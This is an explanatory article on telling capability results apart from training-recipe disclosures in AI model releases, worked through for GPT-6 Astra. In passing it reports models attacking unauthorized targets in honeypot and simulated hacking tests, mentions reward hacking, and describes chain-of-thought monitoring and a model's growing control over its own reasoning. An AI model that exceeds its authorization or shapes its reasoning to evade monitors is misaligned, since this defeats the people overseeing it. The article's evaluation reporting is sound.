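# Capability results and training recipes in AI model releases: what readers can conclude from each

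## What a company publishes when it releases a model

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes documents about the model, and sometimes the model itself. These materials contain two kinds of information. Capability disclosure is information on what a model does when someone tests or uses it, such as benchmark scores, demonstrations and safety test results. Recipe disclosure is information on how the developer made the model: the data, the architecture, the amount of computation, the stages of training, and the objectives and settings of each stage.

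The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the code-editor company Cursor, contains both capability and recipe disclosures. For capability, Cursor reports scores of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public programming tests, and says it measured them "in our harness", meaning with its own software around the model. For the recipe, it says it put an existing model, Kimi K2.5, through "a continued pretraining stage on a large code-dominated data mix". Readers cannot infer either disclosure from the other, because many different data mixes could have led to a score of 61.7, and the same mix could have led to a worse model if a later stage had gone badly.

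### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are usually billions of numbers set during training. The architecture is the arrangement of the calculations that use those numbers.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model that the chip company AMD pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The model has 16 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" (MoE) architecture saves computation by sending each token through only part of the network,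 so only 2.8 billion are active for any one token. AMD then mid-trained the model on selected science and reasoning material, and after that trained it to handle longer texts.

Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions or carries out tasks. Instella-MoE first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It was then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers where one is marked as better, and finally with reinforcement learning.

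In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task and receives a reward for good ones. Cursor's description of its training includes details that a benchmark score would not reveal. For each coding problem, the model produces a group of attempts, each a series of actions such as editing files and running commands, and its weights are then updated according to the quality of the solutions. Cursor rewarded succinctness and good engineering practice as well as correctness. It also added a penalty for effort that rises quickly at first and then flattens, so that the model would be brief on easy requests but still take its time on hard ones. When the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, Cursor treated this as the kind of behaviour that calls for an extra reward term.

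Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so a parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, compares a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters to RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million. The GPT-3 version was almost ten times larger but trained on far fewer tokens, and each model took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to pre-train. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, so 50 of them come to about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations.

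### Benchmarks and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share of correct answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the pre-trained GPT-4 model, before the post-training that produced the version customers used, so readers need to know which version the score describes.

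The harness is the software around a model during a test: the prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and turns. The harness for MMLU is simple. OpenAI placed five solved examples before each question and collected the answer. Programming tests need a more complex one. Cursor gives Composer 2 tools to read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code and the web, and its prompt includes recent files and past messages along with the task. Without a shell, the same weights would presumably score lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. Cursor's phrase "in our harness" matters because such a score measures the model and harness together. Cursor also trained the model inside the harness its customers use, so the harness is part of the training recipe too.

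A company can also release several models as one system. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of OpenAI's public documents, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) note that the company presents GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that picks between them for each request. They argue that routing, tool access and safety tuning make simple comparisons between models harder. A published score for such a system depends on the router's choices as well as the models' abilities.

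### The documents and their readers

The launch post is the company's public announcement to customers, outside developers and the press. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* is typical in addressing business buyers. It describes a model that can take in 256,000 tokens, enough for a 600-page document, and that works with a widely used programming interface. A table compares the model's scores with those of other models.

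A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a model's behaviour, risks and safeguards. It is most useful to safety researchers, regulators, and customers who have to judge a risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is about 210 pages long. It covers tests of the model's help with biological weapons and hacking, its resistance to malicious instructions, its honesty and its possible welfare, and ends with about forty pages of capability results. It also refers to the California and European Union rules under which Anthropic assesses risk, which suggests that regulators are among its intended readers.

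Technical reports are paper-length documents for researchers and engineers. They may or may not describe how the developer trained the model. OpenAI and Cursor, for example, each titled a document "technical report," but the contents were very different. A training-data summary only outlines where the training material came from. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one, partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

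Finally, a company may release the weights, the code, or both, for people who want to run the model on their own machines, adapt it or study its internals. Anyone who downloads a working set of weights can see the architecture and count the parameters, so releasing weights always discloses a little of the recipe, though not the data.

These labels are loose in practice. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 headings. It is therefore safer to classify each statement in a release than each document. Model cards are better known for covering behaviour and risk, but the one for MAI-Thinking-1 also discloses part of the recipe. As quoted by The Stack, a technology news site,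 it puts the pre-training data at 30 trillion tokens and rules out synthetic text from other language models at that stage. In the Claude card, Anthropic's section on training data and process takes up less than a page, but about seven pages of the alignment chapter review training data for problems such as reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task as intended. That chapter includes parts of the recipe because they bear on safety.

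### How results and method came apart

Companies used to publish results and method together. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports GPT-3's test results and lists its training datasets, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the mix. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so about 180 billion came from this dataset, or 0.44 of one pass through it, which is the figure OpenAI reported. The paper also charts training compute.

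By then, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed what documentation should contain. The paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, was a response to failures that came to light only after companies had put models to use, such as commercial face recognition that did badly on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They meant it for a wide range of readers, from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. Their main demand was that developers break results down by group, for instance by age and sex together, so that a good average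 could not hide a bad result for some people.

Mitchell and colleagues asked for less detail about training than about evaluation. Ideally, a card would describe the training data as fully as the test data, but they accepted that the training data might be proprietary and asked in that case for basic facts about its distribution. They also wrote that the section on model details did not require developers to "reveal proprietary training techniques". One of their two example cards, for a classifier of toxic comments, lists its training data as proprietary and adds a short description. A company can therefore follow the format faithfully while keeping its training methods private. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ethics guidelines with actual cards and found that developers mostly emphasize capabilities and reliability, at the expense of matters such as fairness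 and explainability. The study covered only ten cards, so this finding is suggestive at best.

The clearest break came in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with extensive test results but little information about how it was made. OpenAI reported results on dozens of exams and benchmarks, including a score in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It withheld further details about the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

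Competition seems to have mattered more than safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company was secretive mainly because it wanted to keep rivals from copying its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew capable enough to do serious harm.

The GPT-4 report contains part of the training recipe. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), that it had learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data, and that post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgments of answers supply the reward. OpenAI also disclosed some details because they affected the scores. It had deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, in GPT-4's training data. Portions of another benchmark,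 BIG-bench, had got in by accident, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results. Another section covers predicting the final model's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute or less. Its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see how well the prediction worked but not how much compute OpenAI used.

Afridi and colleagues review what OpenAI did afterwards. OpenAI released its later models with a mix of system cards, announcements and model pages. They find that newer models have more real-world uses, while OpenAI shares less detail about them for research. Because this record covers only one company and the GPT-4 decision is no longer recent, it is a poor guide to what any particular developer publishes in 2026.

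### Open weights and an open recipe

A company releasing a model decides separately whether to publish the weights and whether to publish the training recipe, and all four combinations exist. The common labels "open" and "closed" therefore don't fully describe a release.

Anthropic publishes little of the training recipe for Claude Fable 5.1, a model with closed weights. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and mentions filtering, removal of duplicates and its web crawler. It gives no parameter count or compute figure in the section on training. Composer 2 also has closed weights, but Cursor names the base model, the processors, the numerical format, the optimizer and the text lengths used in each phase, and explains several choices in the reinforcement learning algorithm. Cursor's account starts from the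 base model, Kimi K2.5, so readers who want to know how that model was pre-trained have to look in the documents of its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents of 41 models, or groups of variants, against 24 yes-or-no requirements about pre-training. Models with open weights but limited access to data and code scored between 1 and 10, with Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, at 3. Models whose developers also gave substantial access to training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, scored between 14 and 18, with OLMo 3 at 17. Some of this gap is built in, because access to code and data counts in both the grouping and the score. The audit also excluded post-training, so a low score does not show how well a developer described that stage. Still, a score of 3 out of 24 for a model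 that anyone can download is good evidence that releasing a model's weights does not entail publishing its training recipe.

Some releases, such as that of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, include a detailed training recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the mix of prompts used for reinforcement learning, and the developers released the configuration with their training code. The paper reports that reinforcement learning began after 4,200 steps of fine-tuning on long texts for the 8-billion-parameter version and after 2,700 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It also discloses that the training mix included a small part of LEXam, a benchmark of law exam questions, which is relevant to anyone comparing LEXam scores.

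| | Thin recipe | Detailed recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed weights** | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Composer 2 (March 2026), from its base model onward |
| **Open weights** | Ministral 3, on pre-training | Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) |

Meta's Llama models show that releasing weights and disclosing training data are separate decisions. Meta released the weights each time, but its disclosure about the data varied. For Llama 1, it named its data sources and the proportion of training text from each, and Islam and Zaman score that release at 10. They score Llama 2 at 6 and Llama 3.1 at 8. The score rose for Llama 3.1 mostly because Meta better described how it processed the data, but Meta did not publish a breakdown by named source again.

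Developers of a "fully open" model release the weights, the training code, and either the data or enough information to rebuild it. AMD calls Instella-MoE fully open, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* contrasts it with most open-weight releases, whose data and complete recipes remain undisclosed or only partly documented.

The distinction between closed and open weights is also not always clear. In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a detailed technical report for its new models and said that developers would be able to tune the weights because outside hosting companies were going to offer them. If the tuning happens on the host's machines, developers get more access than customers of a closed model normally do, but less than they would if they could download the weights.

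## Sorting the claims in one release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with three main documents: the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*; the system card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); and the EU training-data summary, a seven-page form titled *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The launch post and the system card often put a test result and a remark about training in the same sentence, so it helps to sort the statements before drawing conclusions.

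Each statement about the model can go into one of four classes:

| Class | Example from the Astra release |
|---|---|
| Test result | Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Specific training fact | Some of the training data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Vague statement about training | "targeted training for professional environments" |
| Claim about speed, cost or efficiency | Astra needs about 47% less time per computer task than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model |

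Terms of access, rollout dates and descriptions of how OpenAI monitors its customers are statements about the service, so they don't belong to any of the four classes.

Test results can include proofs as well as scores. In the launch post, OpenAI shares a proof, made with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The previous best bound was 240. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line, but saying that Astra helped doesn't establish how much of the work it did. OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date" also belongs with the test results, and it is only as credible as the scores supporting it.

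Some sentences combine a test result with a claim about training and need to be split before they can be sorted. In the system card's section on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, OpenAI reports high refusal rates and adds, "which we believe reflects the effectiveness of our robustness training". The refusal rates are a test result. Astra resisted between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks, depending on the category. The rest is OpenAI's explanation for those rates. To support it, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with a version that had not gone through the robustness training, but the card compares Astra only with other models.

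### The test for a specific training fact

A statement about training is specific if it would change what a skilled engineer does when building a similar model, or what an auditor checks when examining this one. The phrase "diverse datasets" in OpenAI's system card meets neither condition. An engineer building a general-purpose model would already want diverse data, and the phrase gives an auditor nothing to compare with OpenAI's records.

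OpenAI and Cursor both wanted their models to be brief, but OpenAI discloses only the goal. In the launch post, it writes that it trained Astra to "pull only the context that matters into outputs", so that documents do not repeat unnecessary information. It could have used selected examples, a reward for short answers or some other method. Cursor described the shape of its penalty for effort in Composer 2, so an engineer can try out that penalty.

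Engineers and auditors will sometimes classify the same statement differently, but a statement needs to pass only one half of the test. In the EU summary, OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 as the latest date on which it collected training data. The date is of little use to an engineer, but it gives an auditor a reason to check whether tests built from material published that summer overlap with the data. The shape of Cursor's penalty helps engineers but would interest few auditors.

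Some phrases are only partly informative. OpenAI writes in the card that its work on alignment, which means keeping the model's behaviour within what its users and developer intend, ranged from "the composition of our pre-training data" to how it graded the model in reinforcement learning. Readers learn that OpenAI changed the pre-training data for alignment and did not rely on post-training alone, but not what it added, removed or reweighted. The phrase is therefore still vague, though an auditor could turn it into a good question. The same words appear in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short web page that repeats most of the card's opening. A reader should count the claim once, because the repetition adds no evidence.

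### Forty rows of scores

Most of the launch post is test results. OpenAI lists 40 benchmark rows in nine groups, from computer use to abstract reasoning, and gives a score for Astra in every row. Most of the 17 footnotes describe test conditions, such as a time limit that OpenAI removed, and others cite papers or explain the results on prime numbers. None of the footnotes describes how OpenAI trained the model.

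Five passages in the main text mention training. OpenAI refers to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and "targeted training for professional environments". It also mentions training for relevant output, calls alignment training "core to our approach to deployment", and credits a long-running research program on keeping models aligned with human intent. All five are vague, so the post contains no specific facts about training.

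Some scores differ between OpenAI's documents. The English launch post gives Claude Fable 5, a competitor, 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but a version partly in Filipino gives it 90.2%. The launch post gives Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians. The system card gives 64.7%, because OpenAI found a misconfiguration in its earlier test and revised the number on September 22. Anyone who copies a score should therefore note the document and the date.

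### The reported 100,000 GPUs

One training figure circulated at launch, the number of GPUs (the chips that do the calculations). Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported OpenAI's statement that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer, in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*, traced the number to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave it in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, and to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who posted a similar figure on X. The number does not appear in the English launch post, the system card or the EU summary.

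The chip count passes the auditor's half of the test, because an auditor could compare it with the hardware at the site. An engineer learns much less from it, because a run's compute also depends on the speed each chip sustains and the running time, which these reports don't give. For example, a 90-day run would use three times as much compute as a 30-day run on the same machines.

Reports that take numbers from interviews and social media can also get the units wrong. PC Gamer's article applies Huang's figure of 100,000 to "server racks" of a type that holds 72 GPUs each, which would mean 7.2 million GPUs. The article's headline and Brockman's remark both refer to GPUs, so "racks" is almost certainly a mistake, but OpenAI's documents give no figure to check it against.

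Axios also reported that other models had "a significant role" in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model. This claim is a borderline case. An auditor would want to know whether the supervising models passed on their own mistakes, but the statement does not identify those models or the parts of training they supervised.

### Speed and cost

Claims about speed and cost belong in a separate class because speed and cost depend on both how a model behaves and how the developer built it. The time a model takes on a task is roughly the number of tokens it writes multiplied by the time per token, plus the time its tools take. Testers can count the tokens. The time per token depends on the model's size and architecture, the hardware, and how the company runs the model on that hardware.

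The 47% figure in the table above comes from OpenAI's "latency simulations" on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra may have written about half as many tokens, written a similar number almost twice as fast, or done some of both. OpenAI does not break down the time saving, so readers cannot tell how much of it came from training and how much from the serving hardware.

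OpenAI also claims that Astra finishes tasks 1.9 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol on another benchmark, Mind2Web. That comparison combines the new model with an update to the harness in Codex, OpenAI's programming product. OpenAI also sells a "Fast mode" that runs Astra up to twice as fast at twice the price. Speed is a poor guide to a model's size because it also depends on the harness and the mode.

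Price is a poorer guide to what the model costs to run. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but those prices also depend on what it wants to earn. In the system card, Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, estimated that each successful solution cost roughly a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, "assuming identical per-token pricing". The estimate therefore compares the number of tokens used per successful solution, and a customer who wants to know the saving in money has to put in the actual prices.

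### Training facts in the system card

The card's "Model Data and Training" section has three paragraphs and about 150 words. It is roughly 1,000 characters long, or about 0.4% of the card's approximately 248,000 characters. The share was somewhat higher on launch day, because OpenAI later added one appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on its "dots" agents.

Two of the three paragraphs concern training. According to the first, which is one sentence long, OpenAI trained Astra on diverse datasets, as it did its other models, and filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information. The second is about OpenAI's reasoning models in general, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The third is a note about the scores of earlier models.

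This description can't explain the differences between Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because it applies to all three. In the appendix, OpenAI covers the training of Sol and Luna in one sentence, saying that the types of data and training were the same as for Astra. Yet on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, Sol 81.7% and Luna 43.4%.

The card's more useful training facts are outside that section, beside the tests they help readers interpret. In the section on jailbreaks, for instance, OpenAI explains that it used automated attackers to generate training data. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, a separation that an auditor can check and an engineer might copy.

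OpenAI also ran a honeypot test, in which some very difficult hacking tasks included an extra target that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the extra target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra's result would mean much less if it had practised on similar traps. OpenAI writes that it did not build honeypot training environments to target this test, but that its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI clarified how the test and the training were related.

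The launch post describes this as Astra going beyond its authorized target in "0% of cases". The card also includes a less favourable result from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave Astra simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly. Both documents report real test results, but a reader who saw only the post would think better of the model than the card supports.

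Perhaps the most important training statement in the card concerns the chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI monitors this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it would prefer models that cannot easily control what they write there. In reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its own reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. It also writes that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures", meaning it thinks the rewards did not depend much on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

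This is a specific training fact, since an auditor could ask to see the reward rules. Readers should keep the hedges when they repeat it, though, because "significant" allows for small pressures and "direct" allows for rewards on final answers that also shape the reasoning. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain the difference, but none of the three documents describes the architecture.

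The card has several more facts of this sort. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers that screen its output, to make the two defences less likely to fail together. The training examples came from synthetic data, real use, and a mixture of the two based on threat scenarios. OpenAI also trained in a stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for higher-risk users, and built its rules for users under 18 into post-training.

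All of these facts are about safety training, which makes the card far more useful to an auditor than to an engineer. It has nothing comparable on what made Astra better at programming or mathematics, and OpenAI does not say how many examples it used, how long each stage lasted or how large the penalties were.

OpenAI estimates in the card that part of its automated red-teaming, in which software searched for jailbreaks, took 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in units based on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The figure counts only the computation Astra itself used while under attack. It belongs with the test results rather than the training facts because it describes how extensively OpenAI tested the model.

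### What the EU summary adds

The EU summary has most of the release's specific facts about data, but no scores. In it, OpenAI also states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which the other two documents don't establish. Composer 2, by contrast, began as Kimi K2.5.

The form offers three ranges for the quantity of each type of data, and OpenAI ticked the highest range for all four types it used. Astra's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video entered the training data as transcripts or captions, so the model took in less sound and film directly than the total hours suggest.

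These ranges are wide. The top range for text has no upper limit, so 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens get the same tick. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which puts GPT-3, trained on 300 billion, in the same box as Instella-MoE, pre-trained on 7.1 trillion. A tick in the top box shows only that a model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, which few readers would have doubted of a leading model in 2026.

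Common Crawl is the only dataset that OpenAI names for Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the share of the training mix that came from Common Crawl or any other source, though it published such shares for GPT-3. An engineer can learn that OpenAI trained Astra on web text, source code, synthetic data and other kinds of data, but can't tell from that what proportions to use.

The form also has a field for the most relevant domain names from which OpenAI collected pages. OpenAI lists types of site there instead, such as patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". Website owners can check their server logs for visits by GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but a visit would show only that the crawler requested a page, not that the page passed OpenAI's filters and entered the training data.

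OpenAI says its crawling ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler cannot have gathered the oldest pages, which may come from someone else's archive. The summary names only one crawler, GPTBot, and does not explain the earlier dates.

Two of OpenAI's answers on the form are easy to misread. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it trained Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", but that answer covers only conversations with Astra itself, which was not yet on the market. It ticked "Yes" for its other products and explains that it may use interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. When asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and it describes broad partnerships that may include access to archives that are not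 public. A publisher cannot work out from this how much of the data OpenAI paid for.

The answers on synthetic data are more informative. OpenAI generated some of the training data with its own models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used other internal and third-party models for subjects, languages and tasks where data was scarce. An auditor could ask whether errors in the older models' output carried over to Astra. The summary doesn't name the third-party models, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether their terms allow this use.

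In one entry, OpenAI writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create data "representing real-world knowledge work". This may well be what the launch post calls "targeted training for professional environments", although OpenAI does not connect the two. Even if it is, readers still don't know the amount of data, the professions or the training method.

Finally, OpenAI states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It does not define the lifecycle, so it is unclear whether the summary covers later versions such as GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 or whether they need their own. The ranges are wide enough that the statement can easily stay true, since "more than 10 trillion tokens" will be accurate however much text OpenAI adds. But the collection dates will be wrong if it trains a later version on newer data.

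### Where to look for an answer

| Question | Document that answers it |
|---|---|
| How well does Astra do on programming tests? | Launch post, in six benchmark rows |
| Does it go beyond what the user authorized? | System card, including the outside tests; the launch post has only OpenAI's own results |
| What does it cost to use? | Launch post: $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens |
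| How many parameters does it have? | None |
| How much compute did the training take? | None; press reports give the number of GPUs but not the length of the run |
| How much text did it train on? | EU summary, as a minimum: more than 10 trillion tokens |
| What share of the data was web text, code or synthetic? | None |
| Did OpenAI train it on a particular website? | None; the EU summary gives only types of site |
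| Could ChatGPT conversations be in the training data? | EU summary: yes, depending on users' settings |
| Did the rewards depend on the model's written reasoning? | System card: OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure |

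## Reading a benchmark table

In the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the models were often tested in different ways, and OpenAI gives many of the differences in footnotes. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know which version of each model was tested, who ran the test, and what harness, tools and reasoning effort they used. The reader also needs to know how many attempts counted, which tasks the test covered, who graded the answers, where the rivals' scores came from, and what the company left out.

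### The model and the tester

OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through the API that outside developers use, and it warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. The difference is larger in cybersecurity, because OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the hacking tests, while the launched version of Astra refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym, which asks for such attacks, therefore comes from a version that ordinary customers could not use at launch.

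The Claude columns mix versions too. On ExploitGym and on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of computer use, the scores under "Fable" come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, when Fable 5.1 refused a question, so the 58.1% under Fable 5.1 is a combined score for two models.

Eight of the 40 rows have "internal" in their names, and outsiders cannot repeat those tests. One is a hallucination benchmark, on which OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card omits even the number of test items. The row probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities, because Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's, and OpenAI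 writes elsewhere in the post that Astra makes about a third as many of those claims as Sol.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses "hallucination" for mistakes on a knowledge test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's hallucination rate on that test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 4.2% and 51% rates can both be right, but a reader who knew only the 4.2% would badly misjudge how far to trust Astra's factual claims.

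### Harness, tools and effort

The best-known score from the launch, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depended on a change to the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score is based on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, so 99.9% is not simply the share of games solved.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

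OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but as The Next Web points out, Sol got its score with the standard harness. The comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had argued for the changed settings before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept losing what it had learned about a game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues for these settings because ChatGPT and Codex use them. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific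 settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both positions are reasonable. A developer deciding how to run Astra should care more about the 99.9%, and someone comparing companies' models should use the 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI notes under the table that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". On ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest setting, "max", and 99.9% at "high", one or two settings lower. Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the "max" result with the best one.

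That choice changed little for Astra, but effort can make a large difference. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sol solved 5.8% of a reverse-engineering benchmark at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum, where it used about eight times as many output tokens. A customer who ran Sol at medium effort would get about a tenth of the published performance.

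Small changes in the prompt can also affect scores. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an added developer message (an instruction that applies to the whole task) telling it to avoid needless test files, follow the repository's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI writes that it did not optimize the message for the test and that Codex has a similar one. It does not say whether the Claude models received the message, or what Astra scored without it. In their own benchmark, Spence and colleagues found that adding one sentence explaining how they graded the malware tasks raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 76.3% to 82.1%.

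### Attempts, tasks and graders

OpenAI does not report the number of attempts for most rows in its table. It does for SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test by Spence and colleagues, where Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Scores are comparable only when they use the same number of attempts. The arithmetic of repeated attempts, worked through below, is more complicated than it looks.

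A row may cover only part of the benchmark it names. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and the row's label includes the words "partial score". Astra's 72.6% is therefore not the share of tasks it completed, and it excludes tasks that need a live connection.

Graders range from short programs to other AI models. A program can check a final answer in mathematics, but advice to a doctor is harder to grade. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, and says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure. GPT-5.4 might give higher scores to answers written in the style of OpenAI's models, and readers can't rule that out from the table.

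### Rivals' scores and empty cells

The SRE-Bench row shows how much the source of a rival's score can matter. The benchmark tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from the compiled file, without the source code. Spence and colleagues wrote 19 programs, then compiled and protected them in different ways to get 262 instances. Each instance has six tasks, and a model must complete all six to solve it.

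They tested models under two sets of conditions. In the public setting, every model used the same harness, kept its normal safeguards, and was limited to 500 steps and six hours. In the unconstrained setting, models ran in their own companies' harnesses without safeguards or budget limits. OpenAI's scores for Astra and Sol match the unconstrained results, except for a 0.1-point difference for Sol, but its score for Claude Opus 5 matches the public result.

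| Model | OpenAI's table | Public setting for all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

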